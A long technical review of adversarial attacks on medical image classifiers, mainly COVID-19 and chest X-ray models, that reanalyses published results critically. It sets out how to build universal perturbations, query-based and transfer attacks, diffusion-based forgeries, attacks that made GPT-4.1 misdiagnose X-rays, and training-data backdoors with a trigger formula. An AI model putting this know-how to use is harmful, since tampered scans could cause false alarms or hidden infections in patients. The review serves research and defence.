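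The small test set is a less likely cause of the reversal between small and large attacks. At an ε of 0.009, VGG16 got 9 of 54 X-rays right (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%) and Inception-v3 got 30 (42% to 68%), so the intervals don't overlap. At 0.003 the scores were 40 and 36, a difference that could easily be chance. On the larger CT set, though, Inception-v3's weakness at small ε is too big for chance. At 0.0007 it got 60 scans right, while VGG16 got 106. The reversal therefore looks real for these two trained models, although retraining them might change it.

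*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* describes a different kind of attack, in which researchers hid digital watermarks of varying strength and length in X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. MobileNetV2 again did worst, losing accuracy sooner than two DenseNets. The researchers suggested that this might be because it has fewer parameters. The result supports the 2022 finding about MobileNetV2, but the experiment did not include VGG16.

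### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

FGSM is still used on COVID-19 models. In October 2025, *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models* described using it to make altered X-rays for retraining a classifier. The paper also claims that nobody had tested such attacks on COVID-19 classifiers, but Pal, Gupta and colleagues had published results from such tests four years earlier.

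In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (August 2026) rebuilt the X-ray with an image generator instead of adding a perturbation to its pixels. They used Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a picture under the guidance of a text prompt. Their software compresses an X-ray into a shorter code, adds noise to the code, and has the generator remove it with the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is an invented word with no fixed meaning. The attacker adjusts the part of the system that converts the prompt into numbers until the rebuilt X-ray fools the classifier, leaving the generator and the classifier unchanged. The attack uses no ε, but among the successful candidates the software keeps the one closest to the original.

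They tested this on models for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and for 15 chest diseases, not for COVID-19. They measured damage by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the model tends to score healthy images higher than diseased ones.

| Attack | DenseNet, atelectasis | ResNet, atelectasis | EfficientNet, atelectasis | DenseNet, 15 diseases | ResNet, 15 diseases | EfficientNet, 15 diseases |
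|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| FGSM | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| PGD | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C&W | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every column, but the older attacks it was compared with look weak, possibly because their settings were poor. With the same ε, PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, yet it did less in three of the six columns. With full access to the weights, C&W should be able to push AUROC close to zero, but it left ResNet at 0.69. It would also help to know how the models score X-rays that the generator has rebuilt with an ordinary prompt, because compressing and rebuilding an image may reduce accuracy somewhat even without an attack.

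FGSM left obvious noise across the images, while the diffusion images looked much more like the originals. A clinician who compared the altered X-rays with the originals gave the same reading for 95.9% of those in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8% in the 15-disease test. In the other 26.2%, the attack may have changed the apparent disease as well as the model's answer, which would make those images closer to forgeries than to adversarial examples. The researchers call for future tests to use several radiologists.

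Newer attacks also target vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered 100 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, 25 each of normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to diagnose them. They had no access to its weights, so they computed each perturbation on CLIP, a public model that matches images with captions, and relied on the perturbation transferring. GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of the altered images. In one case, it correctly diagnosed the original image as lung opacity but the altered one as COVID-19, stated high confidence both times, and described findings that matched the wrong diagnosis.

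The 61% is hard to interpret without GPT-4.1's error rate on the same X-rays before the attack. If GPT-4.1 was already wrong on half of them, the attack achieved little. Someone guessing at random among four diagnoses would be wrong 75% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, in a test of questions about pictures, the same way of counting gave an attack "success rate" of 88.8% against an older model, BLIP-2, on unaltered images.

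Zhang and colleagues also set ε as an average over the image, rather than the usual limit on each pixel, and allow larger changes in regions that matter for the caption. For example, if ε is 8 grey levels, the attack could spread half of it evenly and concentrate the other half on one fifth of the image. Pixels in that fifth could then change by 4 + 20 = 24 levels. With the same ε, this attack can therefore make much larger changes over the lungs than FGSM can.

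*When Background Matters* (2026) reports another transfer attack on medical vision-language models, tested on images that included chest X-rays. Its overall score combines the attack's success with the altered image's similarity to the original. On InternVL, whose weights are public, the new attack scored 0.720, compared with 0.591 for an older attack. On GPT-5, it scored 0.418, compared with 0.336. GPT-5 was harder to attack, but because the score includes similarity, 0.418 does not mean that 42% of attacks succeeded.

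### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Several researchers think medical images are easier to attack than ordinary ones. *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* cites experiments in which attackers needed less noise for medical images. It also repeats the explanation that an attack draws the network's attention to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. Pal, Gupta and colleagues connect this with texture. A chest image is full of fine biological detail, and if a network responds to detail outside the diseased area, an attacker has more pixels that can change the score.

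*Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* also reports a second explanation, shared by Apostolidis and Papakostas, that the networks are too large for the task. A network with millions of weights and a few hundred training images can fit every image and still have a loss that rises steeply close to each one, so a tiny change to the image is enough to cause an error. The suggestion that MobileNetV2 is fragile because it has fewer parameters conflicts with this explanation. To test the two ideas, a researcher would have to vary the size of one network and keep everything else fixed.

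Pal, Gupta and colleagues also mention that exposure and positioning are standardised and that developers tend to build on the same few public networks. An attacker can therefore predict what the image will look like and may already have most of the model's weights. This makes an attack more practical, but it doesn't mean that a smaller change to the pixels would be enough.

The best evidence in the COVID-19 studies that these models are unusually fragile is the 2021 CT result, where a change of less than one grey level took accuracy from 84% to 36% on VGG16 and to 21% on Inception-v3. The drop is more striking because the models had only two classes, while a model for everyday photographs may have a thousand, which gives a non-targeted attack many more possible wrong answers. But the CT models were trained on only about 600 images, and a photograph classifier trained on so few might be just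 as fragile.

Other results suggest that medical images are not always fragile. Li and Liu found no loss at an ε of 0.1, and FGSM barely affected the 2026 ResNet model for atelectasis even though it left visible noise. In the watermarking experiment, models lost almost half their accuracy on CT scans, but an imperceptible watermark did little harm on MRI scans of brain tumours. Vulnerability may therefore vary as much within medical imaging as between medical images and photographs.

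In 2026 tests on vision-language models, Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack on everyday pictures and chest X-rays. GPT-4o got 32.0% of the altered everyday pictures wrong, and GPT-4.1 got 61% of the altered X-rays wrong. GPT-4o had been wrong on only 2.2% of the everyday pictures before the attack, but there is no such baseline for the X-rays. The higher figure could mean that X-rays are easier to attack, or just that GPT-4.1 was already poor at reading them.

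## One perturbation that works on most X-rays

The attacks described so far need a new gradient for every image. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single pattern of small pixel changes that an attacker computes once and adds to any image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea with everyday photographs. The perturbations had about 4% of the magnitude of an average image, and under the L∞ bound they changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on the network.

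### How to build one

The attacker needs the model's weights and a set of images, and starts with a perturbation ρ of zero. The method then goes through the images in random order:

1. Add ρ to the next image x and run the model. If the label already differs from the label for x alone, move on to the next image.
2. If the label is the same, compute one FGSM step at x + ρ.
3. If that step changes the label, add it to ρ. Otherwise discard it.
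4. If ρ now exceeds the size bound, project it back.

After the last image, the attacker starts again from the first and makes several passes. Each successful update is

ρ ← Project( ρ + ε·sign(∇x L(x + ρ, C(x))) )

where C(x) is the model's own label for the unaltered image. With an L∞ bound, projection is the same clipping as in BIM. With an L2 bound, it shrinks the whole perturbation by one common factor.

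The four-pixel model from the first section illustrates this. It labels an image COVID-19 when the sum s is above zero, and an FGSM step of 0.03 moves s by 0.24. Suppose the perturbation is limited to 0.05 per pixel. The first image has s = 0.2, and one step lowers it to −0.04, so the attacker keeps the step. The second has s = 0.3, which the existing perturbation lowers only to 0.06. Another step lowers it to −0.18, but each pixel has now changed by 0.06, so projection cuts the changes to 0.05 and s becomes −0.1. The third image is from a healthy person and has s = −0.5. The perturbation has moved it further from the boundary, to −0.9, and a step in the other direction raises it only to −0.66. The label stays "normal", so the attacker discards the step.

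The finished perturbation lowers s by 0.4 on every image, so it hides any infection with s between 0 and 0.4, including in patients whose images the attacker has never seen. It cannot also make the model label a healthy image as COVID-19, because in a linear model a fixed perturbation moves s the same way for every image. Deep networks are more flexible, but Moosavi-Dezfooli's group found a similar tendency in them. A universal perturbation pushes most images into a few "dominant" labels that nobody chose in advance.

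The original method used DeepFool to compute the step for each image. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, replaced it with FGSM so that the attacker could choose which wrong label the model gives. Their targeted version takes a step only if the model does not yet give the target label, and keeps the step only if the model then gives that label.

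### What it saves the attacker

Building a universal perturbation is expensive. Fifteen passes over 13,569 X-rays, the numbers in the COVID-19 experiment below, could take up to about 200,000 gradients, as many as FGSM would need to attack 200,000 X-rays separately. The savings come afterwards, when attacking another image takes only an addition. The attacker no longer needs the weights or a fast computer, and doesn't have to see the image first. A small malicious program between the scanner and the classifier could add the same stored pattern to every X-ray. (The pattern still has to fit the image after any cropping or resizing.)

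Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why one pattern works on so many pictures. For each of many photographs, they computed the smallest change that would move it across the class boundary, and these changes tended to lie in a small number of shared directions. A random perturbation limited to the 100 main directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise of the same size and about 85% for the perturbation from their algorithm.

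A universal perturbation can't do better than the best separate perturbation for each image within the same bound. Its success rate is therefore a minimum for what a white-box attacker could achieve on the same model by optimizing a perturbation for each image.

### The attack on COVID-Net

In *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) attacked two versions of COVID-Net (2020), an open-source classifier for chest X-rays. Its weights and training images were public, so an attacker could realistically have white-box access. Its developers called it a research model and warned against using it for direct clinical diagnosis, but other teams had already built on it.

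The models, called Small and Large, classify each X-ray as normal, other pneumonia or COVID-19. Hirano and colleagues built the perturbations from the 13,569 training images, of which only 152 showed COVID-19, and tested them on 231 other images: 100 normal, 100 pneumonia and 31 COVID-19. Without an attack, Small classified 92.6% of the test images correctly and Large 94.4%.

The researchers set the bounds at 1% and 2% of the average norm of an image. The L∞ norm of an image is the value of its brightest pixel, which averaged 237 in this collection. The L∞ bounds therefore allowed each pixel to change by up to about 2.4 or 4.7 grey levels. The researchers judged all the perturbations almost imperceptible, though they didn't test this on radiologists.

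The table gives the fooling rates on the test images, in per cent, next to those for random noise of the same size.

| Bound | Norm | Small, attack | Small, noise | Large, attack | Large, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | L2 | 58.0 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 3.9 |
| 1% | L∞ | 64.9 | 1.3 | 77.1 | 3.5 |
| 2% | L2 | 87.4 | 16.0 | 85.7 | 22.1 |
| 2% | L∞ | 87.4 | 13.4 | 85.7 | 19.9 |

At 1%, the attack had a far greater effect than noise, and Large was clearly the more vulnerable model. At 2%, the difference between the models almost disappeared, and the two norms gave the same result to the decimal.

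### Why the rates stop near 87%

That coincidence arises because, at 2%, the models labelled almost every normal and pneumonia image COVID-19. Labelling every image COVID-19 would be wrong for the 200 images without it and right for the other 31, an error rate of 200/231, or 86.6%. (This calculation and the others below that start from image counts are not in the paper.) The reported 87.4% and 85.7% correspond to 202 and 198 images, both within two of 200. An attack that pushes every image towards COVID-19, however strong, can hardly produce a higher error rate on this test set. If the models had labelled every image "normal" instead, the error rate would have been only 131/231, or 56.7%.

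The small remaining differences depend on what the fooling rate counts. The paper defines it as the share of images that the model misclassifies, but that doesn't fit the 0.4% figure for random noise on Small, which is one image out of 231. Small misclassifies 17 of the unaltered images (7.4%), so the noise would have had to correct at least 16 of those mistakes. The researchers much more likely counted images whose predicted label changed, which is how their 2021 paper defines the fooling rate.

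If so, images that a model already labelled COVID-19 cannot count as fooled when it gives them that label again. COVID-Net's published sensitivities and predictive values imply that, before any attack, Small gave this label to 28 test images and Large to 33. An attack that pushes images towards COVID-19 could therefore change the label of at most 203 images for Small (87.9%) and 198 for Large (85.7%). Large is exactly at that limit and Small is one image short of it, so the lower figure for Large at 2% does not indicate that it is more robust.

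The class mix also explains most of the gap in fooling rates between training and test images. At 2%, the fooling rate on the training images was 98.5% for Small and 97.4% for Large. Hirano and colleagues attributed the gap to the perturbations having been built from those images. But only 1.1% of the training images showed COVID-19, so a model that labelled every image "COVID-19" would be wrong on 98.9% of them. The perturbations may have worked just as well on new patients as on the ones used to build them.

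### Choosing the diagnosis

For the targeted attacks, Hirano and colleagues measured the share of all images that the model assigned to the target class. At 2%, this share was between 93.9% and 100% on the test images for every target, norm and model. The results at 1% varied much more, and they need to be corrected for images that were already in the target class before the attack.

For example, the L∞ attack on Small with "normal" as its target had a success rate of 64.9% (150 images), compared with 45.9% for random noise. But Small already labelled 108 images (46.8%) normal before any attack. If all of those kept their label, the attack changed 42 of the other 123 to normal, or 34%. The last column of the table shows this corrected rate for each L∞ attack at 1%.

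| Model and target | In target class before attack | With random noise | With attack | Share of other images moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, normal | 46.8% | 45.9% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Small, pneumonia | 41.1% | 41.6% | 61.9% | 35% |
| Small, COVID-19 | 12.1% | 12.6% | 84.0% | 82% |
| Large, normal | 46.8% | 44.2% | 56.7% | 19% |
| Large, pneumonia | 39.0% | 40.3% | 53.2% | 23% |
| Large, COVID-19 | 14.3% | 15.6% | 92.2% | 91% |

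The correction makes the attack's one-sidedness much clearer. On Large, the reported rates are 56.7% for "normal" and 92.2% for COVID-19, but the attack moved fewer than one in five of the available images to "normal", while it moved nine in ten to COVID-19.

At 1%, the attack could easily cause false alarms but could rarely hide an infection. When the target was COVID-19, Small gave that diagnosis to about 80% of the normal and pneumonia images. When the target was "normal", the attack moved about half of the pneumonia images into that class, and when the target was "pneumonia", it moved about half of the normal images. In both cases, Small still recognised almost all the COVID-19 images. At 2%, almost all the COVID-19 images went to whichever class the attacker chose.

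The finding about hidden infections comes from only 31 images. Even if Small had recognised all of them under attack, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would still reach about 11%.

### Why COVID-19 was the easy target

Hirano and colleagues offer two explanations for why the non-targeted attack pushed images towards COVID-19. One is class imbalance. The algorithm looks for a perturbation that changes as many labels as possible, and because the set has so few COVID-19 images, labelling everything COVID-19 changes the most. Labelling every training image "pneumonia" would be wrong for only 60% of them, and labelling every one "normal" would be wrong for 41%.

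The other explanation is the way COVID-Net was trained. Its developers had few COVID-19 images, so they gave errors on those images extra weight in the loss. This may have made the COVID-19 score unusually sensitive to pixel changes.

The random controls favour the second explanation. Random noise is not optimised to find the label that fools the model on the most images, yet at 2% (L2) it raised the number of COVID-19 labels from 28 to 58 on Small and from 33 to 75 on Large. Both models evidently assign the COVID-19 label more often when images become slightly noisier. The weighted loss is one possible cause, though the COVID-19 images might also have come from noisier files. Retraining the same network without the weights and repeating the noise test would help to show whether the weighted loss is responsible.

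Imbalance in the images used to build the attack may still help explain why infections were hard to hide at 1%. When the researchers built the perturbation for "normal", only 152 of their 13,569 images were of COVID-19 patients, so nearly all the updates to it came from other patients' images. An attacker who wanted infected patients classified as normal could build the perturbation from COVID-19 images alone, and might succeed with a smaller one.

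Hirano and colleagues worry that attackers could use targeted attacks to raise or lower the number of reported cases, which might affect how carefully the public behaves. Such an attacker would have to be selective, because a hospital would quickly notice if its software found COVID-19 in every patient. The attack with the highest fooling rate may therefore also be the easiest to discover.

### Skin, retina and chest images

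The same laboratory tested whether other networks shared COVID-Net's weakness. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) used transfer learning to adapt seven well-known networks to three kinds of medical image. The networks sorted skin photographs into seven classes and retinal optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans into four. They sorted chest X-rays only into pneumonia and no pneumonia, with no class for COVID-19. On unaltered test images, the networks' average accuracy was 87.3% for skin, 95.8% for OCT and 98.4% for X-rays.

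The abstract reports success rates above 80%, but the non-targeted results varied widely between the collections. The last column below shows the error rate of a program that gives every image the same label.

| Images | Bound | Fooling rate, seven networks, both norms | Error rate with one label for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 4% | 82.9% to 94.5% | up to 98.7% |
| Retina (OCT) | 6% | 50.3% to 74.9% | 75% |
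| Chest X-ray | 4% | 49.3% to 81.7% | 50% |

The retinal results mostly lie just below 75%, because the four classes were the same size and the networks gave almost every scan the same label. The skin results are higher partly because the classes differed greatly in size. Inception-v3, for example, labelled most skin images as one of two rare conditions. The higher rates therefore don't show that skin classifiers are easier to attack than retinal ones.

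Several networks went well past 50% on the X-rays, which is impossible if every image gets the same label. Under the L2 attack, Inception-v3 classified 80% of the healthy chests as pneumonia and 84% of the pneumonia cases as normal. One fixed pattern had reversed most of its answers, which could not happen with a linear model.

The fooling rates for VGG16 and VGG19 stayed at about 50%, and the researchers considered these models relatively robust, but both were giving nearly all the X-rays one label. VGG16 called most of them pneumonia under the L2 attack and normal under the L∞ attack. With two equally large classes, a fooling rate of 50% is already close to total failure, because a doctor would learn almost nothing from the model's answers. Anyone who knew about the attack could, by contrast, reverse Inception-v3's answers and be right about four times in five.

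The survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* reports a success rate above 80% for both targeted and non-targeted universal attacks on pneumonia detection, a figure that appears to come from the 2021 abstract. Only one of the fourteen non-targeted X-ray results, which cover seven networks and two norms, is above 80% (Inception-v3, at 81.7%).

The targeted attacks on X-rays were more consistent. With an L2 bound of 2%, the networks classified between 94.8% and 98.3% of all images as "normal" when that was the target, and between 92.0% and 95.2% as "pneumonia" when that was the target. These rates include the images that were already in the target class, which were about half of the total. For Inception-v3, the 96.1% reported for "normal" means that the network classified 92% of the pneumonia patients as normal. The difference between the two rates was larger for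 skin images, because harmless moles made up two thirds of the test set. When the target was "mole", the same network gave that label to 93.3% of all images but only 77% of the melanomas.

So sick patients' X-rays were no more resistant to the attack than the others in this set, where the classes were equal in size. This fits the idea that class imbalance and weighting caused COVID-Net's one-sided errors, but the support is weak because COVID-Net's errors were also no longer one-sided at 2%.

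### Compared with photographs

Hirano and colleagues concluded in 2020 that COVID-Net seemed more vulnerable than networks for everyday pictures. They wrote that those networks fail at similar rates only when the perturbation is at least 5% of the average image. They suggested that chest X-rays look so much alike that many of them lie close to a class boundary.

For non-targeted attacks, 5% is a little high, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reached or approached 80% success on all six of their networks at about 4%, which is still twice the bound used on COVID-Net. Targeted attacks are harder to compare because the number of classes varies widely. In Hirano and Takemoto's experiments, a 6% perturbation made VGG16 classify only 29.0% of photographs as "broccoli", but the network had 1,000 classes, and random noise produced that label less than 1% of the time. On small pictures with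 ten classes, a 5% perturbation succeeded more than 80% of the time.

The 2021 X-ray results suggest that the difference is real for chest images. Half of the images were already in the target class, and a 2% perturbation moved at least 84% of the rest into it. But the retinal scans needed a 6% perturbation, more than the photographs needed in some tests, so similar-looking images do not always make a classifier fragile.

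### Does the pattern work on other networks?

An attacker without a model's weights can build a perturbation on another network, but it must also work on the target model. Perturbations often transferred this way in the photograph experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, where one made for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than half of the pictures.

Hirano and colleagues found much less transfer in 2021. Non-targeted perturbations made on Inception-v3 fooled the other networks on an average of about 45% of skin images, but only 10% of chest X-rays and 2% of retinal scans. Targeted perturbations did no better than no attack. The researchers suggest that transfer could be low because medical datasets have fewer classes and often no colour. If chest models in general behave like these, an attacker would have to know which network a hospital uses, and a stolen or published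 copy of its weights would be far more useful than a substitute model.

But the attacker may not need the hospital's images. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that existing algorithms can build universal perturbations for medical classifiers from everyday photographs. The classifiers in that study started from networks trained on such photographs, as many COVID-19 models did. So keeping patients' X-rays private would not be enough to protect a model whose weights are public.

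## Attacks with limited knowledge of the model, and attacks through training data

Most of the attacks on chest images described so far depend on the model's weights. An attacker without them can send the model many altered images and learn from its scores, or use the gradient of a similar model to compute a perturbation that may also fool the target.

### Learning from the model's answers

SimBA (simple black-box attack) is one of the simplest query methods. The attacker makes a small random change, checks whether the score for the correct class has fallen, and keeps the change only if it has. The four-pixel model from the first section gave an infected patient a COVID-19 score of 0.55. Suppose the attacker first brightens pixel 3 by 0.05. The score rises to 0.59, so the attacker darkens the pixel instead, and the score falls to 0.51. Brightening pixel 1 doesn't lower the score, but darkening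 it brings the score down to 0.49. The model now misses the infection, after five queries including one on the original image.

On a real X-ray, changing a single pixel barely moves the score. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, used smooth wave patterns that cover the whole image, and extended SimBA to universal perturbations. In each round, their program picks a pattern at random, adds or subtracts a little of it, and sends a whole set of images with the new perturbation δ′ to the model. It keeps the change if

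Σ p(C(x) | x + δ′) < Σ p(C(x) | x + δ)

where C(x) is the model's label for the unaltered image x, p is the score for that label, and the sum runs over all the images. In a targeted attack, the program keeps changes that raise the total score for the target class.

They attacked three networks that label chest X-rays as normal or pneumonia, with no class for COVID-19. They built each perturbation from 200 X-rays and tested it on 340 others. The perturbation's size was at most 4% of an average image's, twice the largest bound in the COVID-Net experiment. The table gives percentage success rates under the L2 bound, with rates for random noise of the same size in brackets.

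| Network | Any label change | Target "pneumonia" | Target "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 41.8 (2.1) | 91.8 (45.9) | 67.1 (54.4) |
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 (5.9) | 97.6 (42.4) | 53.8 (57.6) |
| VGG16 | 50.0 (1.8) | 97.1 (48.5) | 97.4 (51.5) |

Attackers could easily cause false alarms without the weights. Under the non-targeted attack, the networks labelled most X-rays pneumonia, so the rates reached only about 50%. Hiding disease was harder. The attack made VGG16 label about 95% of the pneumonia patients normal, but on ResNet-50 it did no better than noise. With the weights, Hirano and colleagues had succeeded on every network they tried, using a perturbation half as large.

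ResNet-50's resistance may not be real, though, because a random search can miss perturbations that would fool the network. On retinal scans, the same search changed 5.5% of that network's labels under an L2 bound but 69.3% under an L∞ bound.

Koga and Takemoto say their method needs few queries, but the only figure they give is a limit of 5,000 rounds. Each round sends all 200 X-rays to the model once or twice, so a full run takes between 1 and 2 million queries. At one X-ray per second, that is 12 to 23 days. They argue that the number of queries hardly matters because the attacker needs to run the attack only once and can then use the perturbation on any image. That is reasonable if the attacker has a private copy of the software, but the operator of an online service would have plenty of time to notice the queries.

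An attacker could use fewer images. On skin photographs, perturbations built from 100 images instead of 1,000 still fooled two of the three networks on more than half of new pictures. The method needs a score for every class, so a service that returned only the diagnosis would block it in this form. Other query methods work with labels alone, but Koga and Takemoto did not test a universal version of them.

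### Building the attack on another model

Transfer attacks need no queries to the target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, examined what makes these attacks work. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 models on a public collection of chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases, starting some from random weights and others from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They attacked with FGSM and PGD at an ε of about 2.5 grey levels, which they could already see faintly on X-rays.

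The table gives the average AUROC under attack, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Before the attack, the average was 0.78 for target models with ImageNet pre-training and 0.75 for those without.

| Which models had ImageNet pre-training | Same network design | Different design |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Target only | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Substitute only | 0.63 | 0.65 |

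Attacks worked best when the attacker's model and the target had both been pre-trained on photographs. If the two also had the same architecture, the target did worse than random guessing. Bortsova's group suggest that pre-trained networks keep some of what they learned from the photographs, so their class boundaries lie closer together. When the group shuffled the pixels of a perturbation, the AUROC stayed at 0.75 for models trained from scratch, so noise alone does not explain the drop in performance.

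Training the substitute on other patients' X-rays weakened the attack. When the substitute and target had the same design and were both trained from scratch, the target's AUROC under attack rose from 0.48 to 0.56. When their designs differed, the AUROC hardly changed (0.64 to 0.65) because the attack already transferred poorly.

Many pandemic models were pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on few chest images. The closest match in this study is a set of pre-trained target models trained on about 4,000 X-rays. The researchers attacked them using substitute models trained on other patients' X-rays. The targets' AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.58 when the substitute had the same design as the target, and to 0.62 when it had a different one. The AUROC of similar targets trained from scratch barely fell. But COVID-19 developers often used public images, so an attacker could have trained a substitute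 on the same images, which would probably have made the attack stronger.

Bortsova and colleagues concluded that medical models may not be very easy to attack without access to their weights, because the perturbations became visible before they did serious damage. An outsider could therefore do less damage than the white-box experiments suggest, at least with these two attack methods.

### From ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-B0

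Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether attacks transfer between networks that diagnose COVID-19. They trained ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 to separate COVID-19 from normal X-rays, computed perturbations on ResNet-50, and gave the altered images to both networks. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each network still classified correctly.

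| ε | ResNet-50, FGSM | ResNet-50, PGD | EfficientNet-B0, FGSM | EfficientNet-B0, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.6 | 96.1 | 79.2 | 95.0 |
| 0.05 | 68.4 | 84.7 | 50.1 | 50.9 |
| 0.1 | 50.6 | 55.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Oddly, the images did more damage to EfficientNet-B0 than to ResNet-50, whose gradients the attack had used. Akhtom and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50's design makes it more robust, but they never used EfficientNet-B0's gradients to attack ResNet-50. They also don't report either network's accuracy on unaltered images or on images with random noise.

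At the two larger values of ε, EfficientNet-B0 labelled every image COVID-19, and it missed no infections at any ε. COVID-Net had also labelled more X-rays COVID-19 when they contained random noise. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, and random noise that strong might have produced the same result in EfficientNet-B0 without any gradient. The missing noise test would have checked this.

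FGSM did more damage to ResNet-50 than PGD, which is normally the stronger attack. The researchers suggest that PGD's small steps let the model adapt, but the model's weights do not change during an attack. PGD may instead have taken too few steps, or steps that were too small. The comparison is also uneven, because the PGD results at 0.01 and 0.05 cover only 3,315 and 2,220 images, while the FGSM results cover about 5,250. When Bortsova and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD on chest X-rays, the two transferred about equally well (AUROC 0.55 and 0.57).

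The researchers also name pre-training data as a factor in transfer, but they varied only the later training. They trained a second EfficientNet-B0 on pneumonia images and tested it on the altered COVID-19 test set. It labelled every COVID-19 X-ray normal, even at the smallest ε. A network never trained on COVID-19 X-rays might also label unaltered ones normal, so this result is weak evidence about transfer.

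The results at an ε of 0.01 are the most useful, because a change of that size is hard to see. EfficientNet-B0 was still 95% accurate under PGD, but FGSM caused false alarms for 42% of the healthy patients.

### Perturbations that look like uneven exposure

A perturbation might transfer better if it resembled something that real X-rays contain. Radiation does not reach every part of an image equally, and the gentle variation in brightness that results is called a bias field. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, used such fields as an attack. They multiplied the image by a smooth field B:

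x_adv = x·B

Where the field B is 0.9, a pixel of 200 becomes 180 and a pixel of 50 becomes 45. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so ordinary gradient steps would work, but they produce a field that looks like noise. Tian's group instead described the logarithm of the field with a slightly warped polynomial in each pixel's horizontal and vertical position. The attacker adjusts only the polynomial's coefficients and the warp, so the change in brightness can vary only gradually across the image.

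They tested the bias-field attack on networks that separate pneumonia from normal X-rays. With access to a network's weights, the attack fooled it on 34% to 39% of images, while BIM and C&W fooled it on all of them. But when the researchers gave the altered images to a different network, bias fields succeeded on 6% to 20% of images, and none of the five older attacks succeeded on more than 2.5%.

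The older attacks may have done so badly because of how Tian's group ran them. Bortsova's group got considerable transfer from FGSM and PGD with a change of 2.5 grey levels. Tian's group allowed about 25, but ran the older attacks with Foolbox's default settings, which may have searched for the smallest change that fooled the first network. If so, the images would have ended up just across that network's decision boundary and would have had little chance of crossing another network's.

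Much of the bias field's effect came from its broadest variations. When Tian and colleagues removed the polynomial's lowest-degree terms, the attack's success rate on ResNet-50, with access to the model's weights, fell from 38% to 19%. A badly exposed X-ray might therefore cause some of the same errors without an attacker. Applying random smooth fields of equal strength to X-rays could measure how often that happens.

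### Black-box attacks since 2025

*CoRPA* (2025) describes a black-box attack that changes the medical concepts taken from an X-ray's written report, then has a text-to-image generator produce a new X-ray. It doesn't perturb the pixels of the original. If the new image showed signs of a different disease, it would be closer to a forgery than to an adversarial example, as with the diffusion attack.

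Human judges also rated the transfer attack in *When Background Matters* above two older attacks, though it took longer to compute. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 altered images for each type of scan. They gave the attack an average overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.2 and 2.8 for the older ones. Ratings from people who know they are judging attacks do not show whether a radiologist would notice the alterations during an ordinary shift.

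Researchers have built many chest X-ray models, but there is still little evidence about attacks on them. In August 2026, Pal and colleagues described research on such attacks as comparatively limited and said most evaluations tested only changes made directly to the image.

### Planting a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds the same small trigger to some of the training images and gives those images a false label. For an image x, the altered version is

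x′ = x·(1 − m) + r·m

where m is 1 at the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and r is the trigger's brightness. Training lowers the loss on these images by teaching the network to connect the trigger with the false label. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2017, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). One trigger in that survey is a pair of black-framed glasses, which a person could wear in front of a camera.

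The four-pixel model shows why ordinary tests miss a backdoor. Suppose it has a fifth pixel in the corner that is black, with a value of 0, in every normal X-ray. Training on tampered images gives this pixel a weight of −10. On a clean image the pixel adds −10 × 0 to the sum, so every score is the same as before. If the attacker turns the pixel white, the sum s for the infected patient drops from 0.2 to −9.8, and the COVID-19 score from 0.55 to less than 0.0001. Developers usually measure accuracy on images without the trigger, and they don't know what trigger to look for. Even a tester who knew the trigger was a 5 by 5 square of a certain brightness would have over 226,000 positions to try on a 480 by 480 image.

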